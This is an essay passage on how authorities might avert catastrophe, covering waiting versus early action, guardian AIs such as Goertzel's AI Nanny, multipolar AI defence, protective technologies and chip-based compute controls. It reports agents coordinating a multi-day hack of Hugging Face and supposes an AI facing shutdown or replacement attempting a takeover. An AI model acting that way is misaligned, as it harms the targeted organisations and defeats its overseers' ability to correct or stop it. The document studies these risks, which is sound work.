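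No nuclear war followed, but this doesn't prove that waiting was wise. Some scholars think the danger was always small, and others think the world was lucky. Waiting did give the superpowers time to make war less likely. By the mid-1960s, each had enough well-protected missiles, especially in submarines, to retaliate after any attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. The risk faced in 1948 could therefore be reduced without going to war then. An authority considering early action should ask what else it could do with the time, since it may be able to lower the chance of disaster for much less than C.

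### Guardian AIs

Some writers would have a machine watch for rogue actors. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects AI to change the world soon and unpredictably, has proposed an AI Nanny, a "powerful yet limited" AI that would keep things under control while people worked out what kind of future they wanted. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes a machine with surveillance powers and only mildly superhuman intelligence. It would delay or permanently prevent the Singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world.

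According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, the Nanny's goals would include reinterpreting its goals when people asked it to, preventing any technology that would hinder it, and handing control to another AI at a set time. These goals could conflict. If people decided after five years that the Nanny was a mistake, any replacement they built would be a technology that hindered it. The handover date limits the damage only if the Nanny keeps to it, because nobody else would be strong enough to enforce it.

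Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence, an objection LessWrong also reports. If they are right, the Nanny wouldn't give people much extra time, because they would have to do nearly all the difficult work before they could build it. A machine only slightly cleverer than people may well be easier to understand and correct, but it would also have to defeat every government and company that wants to build something more powerful. A machine that people could easily switch off might not manage that.

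A more ambitious guardian would be fully superintelligent and remove every threat to human survival in advance. To stay in charge, it might have to permanently limit the intelligence of every other mind, including human ones. Like Tegmark's gatekeeper, it would then decide a large part of everyone's future through a single prohibition. A flawed guardian would be as irreversible as extinction, so the irreversibility of extinction does not justify building a guardian whatever the risk. If there is a 10% chance that the guardian would be a catastrophe, people should build it only if the risk of catastrophe without it is higher than 10%.

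Yudkowsky thinks that someone must use AI to stop everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. His rough example is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate this and means it only to show how much power would be needed. Carlsmith asks what else a machine that powerful could do. Only its goals would limit such a guardian, and that would not satisfy republicans.

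AI agents can be rogue actors too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

One alternative to a single guardian is a world with many AIs, in which the cautious ones stop the reckless ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this might fail even if most AIs were well behaved. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and a defender has to protect everything an attacker might target. If there are 200 weak points and each is 99% likely to be secure, there is an 87% chance that at least one is open. Byrnes also thought that cautious AIs would be at a disadvantage because they would obey their owners and the law. An AI that had to ask permission before entering somebody else's computer could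 easily lose to one that didn't.

The objection here is that restraint is too slow when AIs are both attacking and defending. It is strongest if the first reckless AI to attempt a takeover can already succeed. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives some reasons to expect weaker AIs to try first. An AI that thinks its developers are about to shut it down or replace it may try to take over even if it has little chance, because it has nothing to gain by waiting. It might also overestimate its abilities. Such early failures would do some harm, but they would warn people while the danger was still manageable. An authority could prepare for these attempts by agreeing in advance on what its cautious AIs may do in an emergency, so that those AIs don't have to wait for permission while an attack spreads.

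### Better defences instead of force

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to rely more on defences and less on controlling one another. In a 2023 essay, he proposed speeding up technologies such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, which protect people without giving anyone power over them. Bostrom similarly recommends developing protective technologies, such as disease monitoring and air filters, before the dangerous ones they protect against.

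Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others on average. If filters and ventilation prevent 70% of infections, each person infects 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. This works whether the disease came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat. Nobody has to screen a million people for the one who might release it, so there are no false alarms.

Defences also make it safer to wait. In the earlier example, where C was 10 and p was 5%, an authority facing a loss of 1,000,000 had to act on a one-in-5,000 chance of being too late. If defences reduced that loss to 1,000, it would need to act only if the chance was above 19%. An authority that wants to use less force therefore has good reason to spend money on defences such as air filters.

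The post *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* accepts that cheaper defences will do some good, but argues that innovation alone won't give defenders the advantage as widely as enthusiasts suppose. A technology may also protect one country while endangering another. A shield that stopped 90% of incoming missiles would be a poor defence against a full attack, but it might be enough against the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. Its owner could therefore be tempted to strike first. Some weapons may have no good defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be an example.

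Defences still require coercion, because somebody has to make landlords install the filters and taxpayers pay for the vaccines. But having to pay for a filter harms a landlord less than being detained by mistake harms a suspect.

In 2025, Buterin also suggested that governments might want to hold in reserve the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. One way would be to fit large AI computers with a chip that let them run only if several international bodies approved it every week. The approval would cover all such computers or none, so nobody could use it to favour one company or country. Such a blunt power is much harder to abuse than one that can single out a person, but it would still work only if someone could find and stop a company that removed the chips.
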